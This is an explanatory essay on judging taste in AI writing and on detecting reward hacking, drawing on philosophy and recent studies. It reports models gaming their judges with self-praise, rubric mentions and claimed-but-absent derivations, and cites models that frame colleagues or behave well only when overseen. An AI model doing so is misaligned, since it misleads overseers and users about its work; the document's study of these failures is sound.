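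When an instruction is unclear, the first step is to ask its author what it meant. An author who can answer at once already had an intention and only worded it badly, while one who has to think about it is making a decision. OpenAI, for example, could have defined "playful language" to allow one creature per answer. A second goblin would then have broken the rule, and anyone could have checked for one. But the rule wouldn't have shown that an answer with one goblin is better written than an answer with two.

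### A fact about one audience

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) measures models' research taste by comparing their proposals with the papers a community of researchers went on to publish. AI agents received the literature of a field up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals, more than 90,000 in all. The study compared these with papers published in the same field in 2026, using the papers' similarity to one another as a human baseline. The models reached about 26% of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

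These numbers measure how well the models matched what four research communities chose to do. But communities follow fashions, and a proposal that nobody took up may still be good. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests they were weak rather than overlooked. This is reasonable evidence, though the experts may share their field's fashions.

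Companies also define taste by an audience. When Anthropic called its model Opus 4.7 more "tasteful", a spokesperson explained that its outputs were closer to what "an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work" (Axios, *AI's taste test*, 2026). One could test this claim by asking experienced practitioners. A survey of teenagers might give the opposite result without contradicting the claim, which is only about practitioners. A developer therefore has to name an audience before a survey can test whether its model is tasteful.

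The people in the audience may still disagree. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, imagines that Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know both painters' work well and have thought about it carefully, and there may be nothing either could learn that should change her mind. Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless when two people hold opposite beliefs and neither has made a mistake. In practice it is hard to be sure that there is nothing left to learn, so a developer should conclude that a disagreement is faultless only after looking for an unmeasured result, an unclear instruction and an unnamed audience.

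### What a judgement of taste is about

Philosophers disagree about whether faultless disagreement is possible, because they disagree about what a judgement of taste is. The sentence "This style hacked the reward" also means different things under their different accounts.

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starts from the common view that a feeling can't be wrong, because it doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. But he also thinks that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as absurd as saying a molehill is as high as Tenerife. To reconcile the two, he defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of "true judges", people with good sense and fine perception who have practice in the art, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. On this account, a new style hacked the reward if true judges would jointly rate it below the old one and the training judge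 missed this because it lacked one of their qualities. Hume also describes something like the goblins, a "florid and superficial" beauty that pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome.

Hume holds that whether someone is practised or prejudiced is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. This is his reply to the objection that his account is circular, since we seem to need good works to identify good judges and good judges to identify good works. He borrows a test for fine perception from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and both approve of it, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

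In Hume's story, the key proves that the men had tasted something real, but it doesn't prove that a hint of leather makes wine worse, which both took for granted. Similarly, a search of a model's outputs can prove a critic right about a verbal tic without showing that the tic is a fault. Hume thinks rules of art can settle whether something is a fault, but he bases those rules on what has pleased people, so they can't settle it where good judges are pleased by different things. He accepts such differences, and blames nobody for preferring Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. If true judges differ in this way about goblins, his standard can't determine whether the goblins are a fault.

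We can keep the general idea without Hume's rare critics. A quality is *response-dependent* if it consists in how specified people would respond under specified conditions. Colour is a common example, which Hume himself mentions. We take an object's real colour to be the one it appears to have in daylight to a healthy eye. Anthropic's definition of taste has the same form. If quality in prose is response-dependent, then "This style hacked the reward" is the testable claim that the scores rose although the specified readers would respond less favourably to the new outputs.

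Choosing the readers and the conditions is difficult. If we specify the raters whose choices trained the reward model, reading as quickly as they did then, the proxy reward becomes almost the same as the true reward. The only way left to hack it is to exploit the reward model's errors in predicting those raters. If we instead specify poets with plenty of time to read, much of what the model writes may count as a hack. Hardly anyone disputes that color should be judged in daylight by people with healthy eyes, but most of the argument about prose is over which readers to choose. A reader outside the chosen group can also ask why the group's responses should matter to her. A company has good reason to base product decisions on its customers' responses, but that doesn't show that her taste is mistaken.

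*Relativism* tries to accommodate both tastes. Kölbel motivates it with a short proof that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose Reader 1 believes the new style is worse and Reader 3 believes it isn't. If it is worse, Reader 3 believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Reader 1 does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The proof doesn't depend on the subject, so it would rule out faultless disagreement about anything.

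Realists accept the proof and conclude that one of the readers is wrong. The true reward would then exist, but it might be impossible to discover. Kölbel finds it puzzling that one reader could be wrong when both are informed and have reasoned well, because a flawless method would then have led to a false belief. Other philosophers say that each reader is describing her own preferences. Both can then be right, but they no longer disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not".

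Kölbel defends a stronger relativism, in which both readers are considering the same claim but its truth depends on a perspective. A belief is a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective, which blocks the proof. In John MacFarlane's version, truth depends on the taste of whoever is assessing the claim at the time. A user who called the goblins delightful in November and is sick of them by March should now say that the November claim was false. On either version, "This style hacked the reward" can be true for Reader 1 and false for Reader 3, with no neutral position from which to overrule either.

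But if each reader is right from her own perspective, it is hard to see why they should argue. Perhaps they argue because a product needs a default style and only one of them can get the style she prefers. That is a conflict over what to do, and it would remain even if they agreed about every truth. It is also possible to accept faultless disagreement without being a relativist. *An Absolutist Theory of Faultless Disagreement in Aesthetics* rejects the inference from such disagreement to relativism about truth.

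*Expressivists* think that a judgement of taste expresses an attitude and doesn't describe anything. "The new style is worse" is closer to a boo than to a report, so neither reader holds the kind of belief that Kölbel's proof requires. On this view, someone who says that the style hacked the reward is partly reporting that the style changed as the score rose, and partly disapproving of the change. This fits the difference between drift and decline quite well. Two people can accept the same goblin counts and still disagree about the word "hacked", because only one of them disapproves of the change.

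The best-known objection, from the philosopher Peter Geach, concerns sentences containing "if". A developer might argue, "If the new style is worse, the judge needs repair. The new style is worse. So the judge needs repair." This argument is valid. But someone who says only the first sentence hasn't disapproved of any style, so if "worse" just expresses disapproval, it is unclear what the word means there. Expressivists reply that the sentence expresses a commitment, roughly to disapprove of the judge if one disapproves of the style. Philosophers still disagree about whether this explains why the conclusion follows.

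A developer needn't choose among these accounts before starting work. Under all of them, people can be wrong about matters of taste because they have misread or forgotten something. Kölbel's example is a man who thinks one actress is prettier than another only because he has forgotten what the second looked like. None of the accounts affects how many words a story contains. Their disagreement matters for the questions that remain once the developer has separated out those with answers.

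### The parts of a short story

Suppose a user asks for a 1,000-word ghost story set in Lisbon and told in the first person. We can split the question of how good the story is into parts.

| Part | Has an answer | May not have one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | How many words it has | Whether it would be better shorter |
| Instructions followed | Whether it is set in Lisbon and in the first person | Whether it has enough of Lisbon in it |
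| Contradictions | Whether a brother who drowned on page one turns up alive on page three | Whether this is a slip or a good twist |
| Meaningful sentences | Whether several readers, asked separately, explain a sentence in the same way | Whether every sentence needs a shared meaning |
| Cliché | How often a phrase occurs in earlier writing | How much familiarity is too much |
| Voice | Whether the narrator sounds the same throughout | Whether the narrator is good company |
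| Overall merit | Which of two stories most of a named audience prefers | Which is better when that audience is divided |

Each part of the task, even length, involves something to find out and then a question about how much it matters, so one can't simply label each part as fact or taste. An instruction can move a question from the right-hand column to the left by giving it an answer. If the user says that the brother must stay dead, his return is an error.

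The left-hand column can also be harder to fill in than it looks. In *AI-slop, GrantaGate and Bad Writing*, Chakrabarty matched phrases from a prize-winning story against earlier texts. One reader replied that the matching phrases, such as "Something coiled inside her", weren't especially rare, and asked to see the same tool applied to something written in 2020. The request is sensible because a count of borrowed phrases means little without a count for ordinary human prose. Whether a phrase is a cliché also depends partly on what its audience has read.

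Many complaints about AI writing use the word "slop", which covers at least two faults. One is bad thought, meaning writing that is superficial, contradictory or incoherent. The other is a recognisable register, the phrases and rhythms that readers associate with language models. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. In the table, contradictions and empty sentences are mostly bad thought, while cliché and voice have more to do with register.

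A blogger who drafts posts with Claude first used a single model as an overall judge to pick the best of several versions. When the blogger ranked human paragraphs and model rewrites blind, the human text came out ahead in 90% of cases, but the model judge preferred it in only 5%. So the blogger treated the two faults separately, using a program to count known verbal tics and a panel of model critics that each looked for one kind of faulty thinking. In a second blind test, on 40 new paragraphs, text revised this way over several rounds clearly beat a single rewrite by a leading model and did about as well as the human originals.

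This is encouraging, because the narrow questions seem to have worked where "Which is best?" had failed. But the new method also involved several rounds of revision, so the test can't show how much the separation contributed. The only reader was the blogger, who recognised some of the paragraphs, so the result may not hold for other readers.

### Where trained readers agree

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors read news articles and short answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled each with one or more of seven categories. They hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. But between 64%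 and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted in the news articles overlapped with passages highlighted by another. Some of that overlap would occur by chance, particularly if the editors highlighted a lot of text. Still, it looks as if they noticed many of the same things but judged the texts differently overall.

Agreement also varied by category. Shaib and colleagues prefer a second measure of agreement, Gwet's AC₁, because kappa can be very low when some labels are much more common than others.

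| Category | What it covers | AC₁ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Errors and invented claims | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Bias | One-sided or unsuitably subjective wording | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Density | Many words with little content | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation or sentence structure | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Relevance | Material that doesn't suit the task | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language | 0.24 | 0.01 |
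| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Measured by AC₁, the editors agreed most about factual errors and much less about tone, as one might expect. Their low agreement about structure is more surprising, because a computer can count repetitions. But the editors were judging which repetitions were faults, and two people can disagree about that even when they see the same repeated phrase. I would not rely much on the exact order of the categories, because agreement measured by kappa is low in all of them and most of the differences disappear.

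 The texts were also news and short answers, and a ghost story has no factual errors in the sense that a news report does.

In a trial round, five editors marked the same texts and then met to compare their work. Most of their disagreements were about terminology and how to label, rather than taste. For instance, they disagreed about whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar. This is the same problem as in the chess example, but with people instead of a model. A developer can check for it by asking readers what they thought the question was before treating their disagreement as a difference of taste.

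### Readers who don't mind nonsense

The novelist Lincoln Michel has found that readers disagree even about contradictions and meaningless sentences, which look like the safest candidates for faults that everyone would recognise. *MFA vs. LLM* (2025) is Michel's line-by-line reading of a short story about grief that an OpenAI model wrote and Sam Altman posted. One of the story's most admired lines was "Grief, as I've learned, is a delta". Michel asked what it meant. If the delta is a river's, it is unclear how grief resembles one, and if it is the mathematical symbol for a difference, the line means only that grief is a difference. But the literary scholar Ezra D. Feldman, in an interview that Max Read quotes, singled out the same line as good.

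Some readers objected to Michel's whole approach. According to *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* (2026), they admitted that the metaphors were mixed and the sentences unintelligible, but asked, in effect, "who cares if sentences mean anything?" Michel's second example is a story, possibly written with AI, that won a regional prize after the judges praised its "lyrical precision". It contains the sentence "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink."

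Michel concludes that the prize judges didn't care about meaning either, but they may have failed to notice the problem, or found a meaning that Michel missed. If a judge didn't notice that a sentence was empty, a second reading might change the verdict. A judge who found a meaning can explain it, and we can see whether other readers find it too. The readers who wrote to Michel are a harder case, because by Michel's account they had noticed everything and liked the story anyway.

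Hume's essay gives some support to both sides. He thinks every composition, even a poem, is a chain of reasoning that a good judge must be able to follow. But he also describes a reader who "pardons twenty absurdities and defects" for one moving stroke, and calls such preferences innocent. He says Ariosto's poems please despite their incoherence, and adds that if the incoherence itself pleased, it couldn't be a fault. A reader has to notice an absurdity before pardoning it. So whether a sentence makes sense can often have an answer, though how much that should count may be a matter of taste.

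Michel suspects that such readers would admire any flowery nonsense, and suggests replacing the praised lines with gibberish to find out. Nobody seems to have tried this on them, though language models do sometimes praise nonsense. If the readers liked the gibberish just as much, we would know that their praise didn't depend on what the original lines said. They would then be wrong to call the lines profound, though they could still enjoy the sound without being mistaken. Michel doesn't say how many of these readers there are, so they could be a large part of the audience or a handful of people with strong opinions.

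Coherence is therefore a requirement only if someone makes it one. A detective story needs it, because a reader can't solve a murder if the story places the suspect in two cities at once, but a surreal poem may not. If the developer requires coherence before training, and the judge's scores then rise while contradictions multiply, the model has hacked its reward in the usual sense, regardless of what Michel's correspondents think of the stories. If nobody required coherence, the developer can still report that the stories became less coherent, but needs a further argument to say that they got worse.

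## Checking whether the output addresses the judge instead of the task

We can identify one kind of reward hacking without a standard of quality. Suppose a user asks for a poem about the sea. The model writes one and adds a note saying that the poem is vivid and original and does everything the user asked. If the judge gives a higher score because of the note, it has rewarded something other than the poem, whether or not the poem is any good.

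This suggests a narrow definition, in which an output hacks the reward if its score depends on material that is aimed at the judge and contributes nothing to the work requested. We can find out by experiment whether the score depends on that material, since this is a fact about the judge. Whether the material contributes to the work depends on what the user asked for.

The definition avoids disputes about taste because the poem is the same with or without the note. Every acceptable standard for poems must rank the two versions equally, so the difference between their scores can't come from the poem's quality.

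### The removal test

To apply the definition, a developer can look for features that have become more common during training, especially in high-scoring outputs. The developer can then remove a suspect feature, leave everything else alone and have the same judge grade the output again. If removing the feature would make the text much shorter, it may be better to neutralise it, for example by replacing it with a bland note of the same length or by telling the judge to ignore it. The output has hacked the reward if the score falls and the work is unchanged.

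A person has to check that the work is unchanged. With a poem or a greeting card, it helps to ask which words the user would copy and use.

Suppose the average score for poems rises from 6 to 9 during training, and the new poems come with notes while the old ones didn't. If the new poems score 6 without their notes, the notes account for the whole increase. If they score 8, the notes account for a third of the increase, and the rest comes from something in the poems that the judge scores higher. Judges can also give the same text different scores each time, so the developer should grade many outputs and include some edits that shouldn't matter, to see how much those change the scores.

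### Explanations and claims of success

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, found that models trained on writing tasks do learn to add such notes. They trained the same base model with two kinds of reward. One came from an ordinary reward model that gave each response a single score. The other, their own method, came from a language model that compared responses in pairs and wrote a critique before scoring them. They then measured how much of each response was redundant explanation, meaning text that justifies or praises the response. For comparison, they also measured a third model trained to imitate example texts.

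| Model | Average length | Average explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ordinary reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Trained to imitate examples | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The original table doesn't give a unit for the lengths, so the shares are easier to interpret. The two training methods also differed in more than the reward model, and the comparison measures length, not how many points an explanation was worth.

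In one example, a user wanted the text of a farewell card for a cat of fifteen years. A model trained on the ordinary reward model wrote four versions and then explained its design, saying that the words "fifteen years" bring out the depth of the bond, which nobody would copy onto the card. A model trained with Jia and colleagues' method also explained its design, in five points, so the method hadn't eliminated the habit. Both responses ended by suggesting that the user add details about the cat, which is useful advice even though it isn't part of the card.

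Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) came closer to a full removal test in *OPD Before RL*. They trained models on science questions, with a language model marking each answer against a rubric. One model first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the rubric or asserting their own quality.

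One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model's answer stated that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived", that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave the answer full marks because it claimed to contain a derivation. A model trained with the researchers' own method wrote out formulas and scored 0.648 out of 1.

The researchers left the claims in the flagged answers and had the same judge regrade those answers. They told it not to award credit for claims alone and required it to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The first model's average score over all its answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

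A judge with stricter instructions might mark any answer down, including an honest one. The average for the researchers' own method fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is a weak control, because the search flagged just 1.7% of that model's answers and the rest kept their old scores. The final evaluation in *OPD Before RL* has a better design, in which a different judge read every answer and gave two verdicts on each criterion, an ordinary verdict and one that disregarded text aimed at the grader.

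The instructions for that judge also list what counts as such text: mentions of the rubric, unsupported claims of success, plans for an answer that never arrives, copied keywords and padding. The judge must not penalise ordinary mistakes or "weak prose", so a bad poem can pass this test. A good poem can fail if it comes with a boastful note.

Sometimes the removal leaves very little. In another run, the model was asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, and it responded with instructions for writing an answer, such as providing a quantitative example. The judge gave this response 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered the run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The same thing could happen in fiction if a judge credited an outline for promising that the third chapter would be moving.

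### Planting the judge's mistake

In these studies, the researchers had to work out afterwards what the judge was rewarding by mistake. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the mistake themselves. Their training environment, CHERRL, has two judges. One grades the response against a rubric. The other looks for a single chosen feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

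training score = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The feature might be certain words, a warm closing phrase, a three-part format or praise for the response itself. The researchers decided beforehand that the bonus has nothing to do with the quality of the work, so exploiting it is a hack by construction. They don't need to edit any text to run the removal test, because they can subtract the bonus.

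They tried the four features on two sets of tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score levelled off or fell. A bonus for self-praise also lowered the model's score on a health benchmark, which was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

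CHERRL records the bonus separately, so it can also show when a hack began. An average bonus of 0.1, for example, means one response in five has the feature. The researchers dated each hack to the step at which the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often, so the dates are reasonable reference points but not exact.

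They then tested whether automated detectors could find these dates from the training records without seeing the bonus. Their own detector, an AI agent, compared early and late responses, then narrowed its search. A general coding agent, Claude Code running an Opus model, worked from the same records. A simpler monitor read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Planted feature | Reference step | CHERRL's agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
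|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Certain words, health | 91 | 86 | 110 | missed |
| Warm closing, health | 68 | 75 | 90 | missed |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | 450 | missed |

CHERRL's agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the format run, where the feature spread gradually and different thresholds gave dates from step 301 to step 443. All six runs contained a hack, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

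A detector can also date a hack correctly but misidentify the feature involved. In the health run with a bonus for self-praise, another version of the agent dated the hack to within one step but described it as a format template. A developer who relied on that description would remove the template, see little change in the score, and perhaps conclude that nothing was wrong.

The model also tended to exploit a feature sooner if it was already associated with good responses. In the first 60 steps on the health questions, warm closings were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses, and that hack began at step 68. Self-praise was less common in the successful ones, and that hack began at step 460. The CHERRL researchers suggest that reinforcing good responses also reinforces the habits that appear in them. Six runs can't establish this, but if it holds generally, the habits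 a model exploits first will often be the hardest to separate from good writing.

### Hacking reward and seeking it

The removal test can't show whether the model was thinking about the grader, though the phrase "aimed at the grader" may suggest that it was. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the act of reward hacking from the motive of *reward seeking*, which is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the conclusion.

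Reward hacking and reward seeking can occur separately. The boat that circled for power-ups hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A programming model might think of writing the expected answers into its code and decide against it because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward but hasn't hacked it. If it decided that the cheat would be rewarded and went ahead, it would be doing both, and a model that just solved the problem would be doing neither.

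The definition should therefore depend on what the text does rather than why the model wrote it. A note praising a poem mainly serves to influence the judge, even if the model added it out of habit. A model might also write an excellent sonnet only because it expects the judge to like sonnets, but applying the removal test would leave the sonnet unchanged.

A model's written reasoning can give some evidence of motive, but it may be ambiguous. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write stories for prompts from the forum r/WritingPrompts. During training on a reward model alone, the share of its reasoning that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%. The model may have been working out what would score well with that forum's readers, or it may have been repeating a phrase that happened to accompany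 high scores. Thinking about the readers would not by itself show that the model was reward hacking, since human writers do that too.

Meinke believes current models generally seek reward, and considers this a different problem from the older hacks. A competent reward seeker behaves well under oversight but may misbehave when it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

### Why the habit matters

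A boastful note under a poem does little harm, but a model that learns to write such notes may be learning something more general. Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *School of Reward Hacks*, using harmless writing and programming tasks, each with a stated metric that a model could exploit. For example, if the metric for a poem counted rhymes, the model could submit a list of rhyming words. Models trained on examples of such exploits also behaved worse in other settings.

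Those models learned from demonstrations, but Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, showed that hacking learned through reinforcement can have a similar effect. They gave a model programming problems with faulty tests, along with hints about how to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of misalignment, including one in which it could frame a colleague for misconduct to expand its own role. Its results on these tests did not decline in runs where it never learned to cheat.

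The effect largely disappeared when the training instructions said that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. It seems to matter whether the model learns the behaviour as a violation or as something permitted. If so, a model that writes about goblins because its instructions invite them should be less likely to behave badly on other tasks than one that learns to deceive its judge.

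Giving permission in advance didn't work as well. Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then approved of hacking when asked, but after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny also mention that other researchers have traced broad misalignment to narrow training on aesthetic preferences, so training on taste may have wider effects even without reward hacking.

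Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared a model's internal activity when it decided to cheat at programming with its activity when it declined, and used the difference to steer the model. Steering away from cheating also reduced hacking on the non-programming tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. When they steered towards cheating while the model wrote short stories, the characters lied more often when asked awkward questions. A story isn't worse because its characters lie, but the effect is notable because the difference used for steering came from programming.

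A developer can therefore have good reason to correct the habit even if there is no fact about how good the poem is, because the model may do the same in other tasks. Someone who asks a medical question needs an answer, and a response that only claims to give one could do real damage.

### When the work itself pleases the judge

The removal test works best when the text aimed at the grader is separate from the work. In fiction it often isn't, because all writing is aimed at an audience. For example, a showy metaphor that pleases the judge is also part of the story.

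In an experiment by Baldo and colleagues, a language model read a sample of the stories every five steps of training, described a habit that the reward model seemed to favour, and turned it into a penalty. Some of these habits, such as stray text characters in the middle of a sentence, are easy to separate from the story. Most are part of it, including sentimental epilogues, villains who change their minds after one short speech, and lines from the prompt that return as a refrain. One can cut an epilogue and see whether the score falls, but this also changes the story's ending. To say that the epilogue contributed nothing, one has to make a judgement about endings, which the test was meant to avoid.

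Some habits are a problem only when repeated across many outputs. By the end of training on the reward model alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, though the word belongs in a single story about a galactic empire. Baldo and colleagues make the same point about a counselling model that came to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay", which is harmless in any one reply. The removal test looks at outputs one at a time, so it can't detect this kind of fault. It also misses hacks that leave something out, such as a policy that wins by refusing.

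The goblins raise both problems. OpenAI linked them to the Nerdy score by comparing different outputs for the same task, but those outputs may have differed in other ways too. A removal test would replace "a goblin in your code" with "an error in your code" in a single answer and apply the Nerdy score again. If the score fell, that would mean it depended on the goblin. Whether the answer is a hack would still depend on what else the change removed.

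| Text in the answer | Is the work the same without it? | Result if the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| A closing note saying that the answer is playful, as requested | Yes | A hack |
| "Goblin" used in place of "error" | The explanation is, but the tone isn't | Depends on whether the tone was part of the request |
| A goblin whose habits explain how the error arises | No, the explanation needs rewriting | Not a hack by this definition |

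Most disputed cases are probably like the one in the middle row. Under the Nerdy instructions, a playful tone was part of the request, so removing the goblin removes some of what was requested. Elsewhere nobody had asked for that tone, but OpenAI didn't apply the Nerdy score there, so the goblins in those answers couldn't have raised it.

The Nerdy score resembles the bonus in CHERRL, since both reward a feature of style. But the CHERRL researchers had decided in advance that their feature was worth nothing, and OpenAI had made no such decision about goblins. If an answer has five goblins and the score falls a little with each one removed, the test shows that the judge rewards goblins, but it can't show which of the five, if any, the answer doesn't need.

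## Comparing the training judge with a held-out judge

The removal test only works on a feature that someone has already noticed and can take out. When nobody knows what the judge is rewarding, a developer can get a second opinion from a *held-out judge*, whose scores play no part in training. At regular intervals, both judges grade the same outputs, and the developer calculates

gap = training judge's score − held-out judge's score

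On this definition, the policy is hacking its reward if the gap keeps growing as training goes on. The clearest sign is a held-out score that falls while the training judge's score still rises. The size of the gap at any one step means little, because one judge may just give higher scores in general.

The hidden tests in SpecBench work on the same principle, but they check a program against its specification, while a held-out judge gives another opinion, which may also be wrong.

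### Rising and falling scores

The test comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model to compare pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models to predict the results, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked its scores from both. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

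In the simplest kind of optimisation, the language model writes many responses and the small reward model picks the best one. The large model's score then followed the formula

R = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the model's ordinary ones, α is how fast the score improves at first, and β is how fast the improvement runs out. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back at zero when d reaches 5. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so the score held up for longer.

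A gap can also grow without anything getting worse. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus a random error that has nothing to do with it. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both are normally distributed,

expected gain in true reward = gain in proxy × variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, the expected true reward rises by 1 when the proxy rises by 2. The gap between them grows by 1, but the responses are still improving. Noise of this kind can't make the true reward fall, so Gao and colleagues looked for another cause. They thought the main cause was probably that a reward model learns rules that hold only for ordinary responses. For instance, it may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when the answers are already too long.

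A falling held-out score is therefore much better evidence of hacking than a widening gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a regime where raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward, so a widening gap alone does not qualify.

These experiments have a true reward only because the researchers chose the large reward model to serve as one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make this stand-in much larger than the proxy, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture. Gao and colleagues warn that labels may not match what people really want, and that different reward models may share errors. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI also conceded that human preferences can fail to measure what matters, but said it was "setting that issue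 aside". Anyone applying the test to taste has to address that issue.

### The same answers, graded twice

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the test to models that learn from rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, each with its own list of criteria. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked each criterion as met or unmet. The held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost 20 times as much, which was too expensive for grading every answer during training but affordable for occasional checks.

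Every 20 steps, the model answered 1,000 medical questions it had never seen in training, and both judges graded the answers against rubrics written by physicians. New questions matter because a policy can look excellent on the questions it was trained on. In this case, the reward on those questions eventually averaged 98%.

Both judges' scores rose at first. The held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to as much as 44. When the researchers repeated the experiment with science questions, the held-out score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

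Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't explain this. A constant error in either judge can't turn a rising score into a falling one. If the held-out judge always scored 10 points too low, for example, its whole curve would move down by 10 but still peak at the same step.

An error that changes with the outputs can make the two judges' scores diverge. If the held-out judge penalizes bullet points and the policy uses more of them as training continues, that judge's scores will fall even if the medical content stays the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge is "not ground truth" and that the divergence alone can't rule out a judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions hit the length limit. A reader can confirm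 that a placeholder list is empty without trusting either judge.

The researchers also tried to prevent the decline with rubric dropout, which removes a random share of the criteria from each rubric at every training step. If a rubric always rewards good organisation, the policy can earn those points by opening every answer with a tidy summary. When that criterion is sometimes missing, the trick earns points less reliably, while an answer that is good in many ways still scores well. The judge grades all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

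| Criteria removed | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

All these scores come from the held-out judge. Dropout made little difference to the peaks, but the scores fell less afterwards. On the science questions, the model trained with half the criteria missing still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Removing similar criteria together helped a little more, because a near-copy of a missing criterion could no longer reward the same trick. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse on the medical questions than removing none. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two on the medical questions could be due to chance.

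### Faults in the judge and faults in the rubric

A high score can mislead because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two problems separately.

To measure the judge's mistakes, they trained some models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three held-out models from different companies regraded the answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated

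exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ all newly credited criteria

with each criterion weighted by its points. When the weak judge trained a model on medical questions, the rate rose from 39% to 65%. By the end, about two thirds of what looked like new progress was credit that the whole panel rejected. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

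Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. A judge of fiction could easily do the same, for instance by crediting a story for resolving both its plots when it resolves only one.

But even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original medical model's answers with those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

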